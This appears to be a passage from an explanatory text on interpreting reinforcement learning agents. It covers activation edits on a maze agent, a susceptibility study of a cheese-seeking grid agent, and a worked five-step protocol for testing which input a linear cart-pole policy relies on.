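These changes may work in a way the network never uses during normal play. Some of the researchers' other edits redirected the agent by changing a single channel at one location, and most of these required values beyond 99.9 per cent of those in ordinary play. Setting activations to zero gives better evidence, because zero is within the normal range. When the researchers zeroed the activations for three arms of the maze, the agent always went to the fourth. It still avoided the zeroed arms after they shuffled the objects, so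 this activity seems to mark places worth visiting rather than particular objects.

#### Testing a claim about training

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studied how a simulated mouse learns to find cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In 40 per cent of training episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agents typically learned to head for the corner early in training and learned to head for the cheese later.

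A susceptibility measures how closely one part of the network is tied to one starting position. To estimate it, the researchers sample many slightly altered copies of the trained weights. They then calculate whether changes to one layer that reduce the agent's overall return also affect its results from that starting position.

Early in training, positions with the cheese next to the corner and the mouse along the top row or left column unexpectedly stood out. Elliott and colleagues predicted that these positions helped the agent move on from the corner to the cheese, then retrained agents without them. The share of training runs that learned to seek the cheese fell from 91.4 to 67.0 per cent. When they instead removed the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner, the share was 89.0 per cent, so having fewer starting positions did not alone explain the drop.

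The researchers also expected directions with distinctive susceptibilities to be harder to override by changing the network's activity. This was true on average, but when the cheese was in the corner for half of the training episodes, "right" and "down" were hard to override even in runs where their susceptibilities were not distinctive.

Random differences between training runs also affected what the agents learned. Even when the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, agents from 80 of 101 runs treated one or two directions differently from the rest, and those directions varied from run to run.

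### A testing protocol for cart-pole

The linear cart-pole policy from earlier has an action margin for pushing right of

m = 0.1x + 0.5v + 4θ + ω.

Searching within a ball of radius 1, with angles in radians, gave an optimised input in which the pole's angle supplied 93 per cent of the margin. This suggests that the policy chooses its pushes mainly by the pole's angle. If so, changing the angle in ordinary observations should reverse more pushes than changing any other measurement.

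Suppose the four measurements vary independently in the rollouts, following bell curves centred on zero with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.5. The researcher can then test the claim in five steps:

1. Repeat the search on at least 100 untrained policies. The claim fails if the angle often supplies as large a share there. With weights drawn from the same bell curve for every input, this happens in fewer than one untrained linear policy in 100, so the claim passes.
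2. Compare each push with the recorded measurements. The claim is doubtful if pushes match another measurement's direction more often than they match the direction of the lean. They match the lean 61 per cent of the time and the direction in which the pole is tipping 82 per cent of the time.
3. Replace one measurement with its value from another recording, chosen at random, and leave the rest alone. The claim fails if another measurement reverses more pushes than the angle does. Replacing the angle reverses 15 per cent, cart velocity 19 per cent and angular velocity 40 per cent, so the claim fails.
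4. Start simulator episodes with the pole leaning one way and swinging the other, both by ordinary amounts. The claim fails if the push usually follows the swing. With θ = 0.05, ω = −0.5 and the cart at rest in the centre, the margin is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the policy pushes left although the pole leans right.
5. Set the policy's weight on the angle to zero, run 100 new episodes, and do the same for each of the other measurements. The claim fails if losing the angle shortens episodes no more than losing something else.

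If a measurement accounts for a share s of the margin's variance, replacing it reverses the push with probability arccos(1 − s)/π, which gives the percentages in the third step. For the angle, s is (4 × 0.05)²/0.355, or 0.11. In real rollouts the measurements are correlated, so the replacement should come from a recording in which the other three are similar. Otherwise the test could create impossible states.

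The fifth step could still favour the angle. Even if the angle affects few individual pushes, it may be essential for keeping the pole up, because small errors accumulate over many time steps. That result would support a different claim, that the policy needs the angle to keep the pole balanced. The researcher should test that claim on new episodes.
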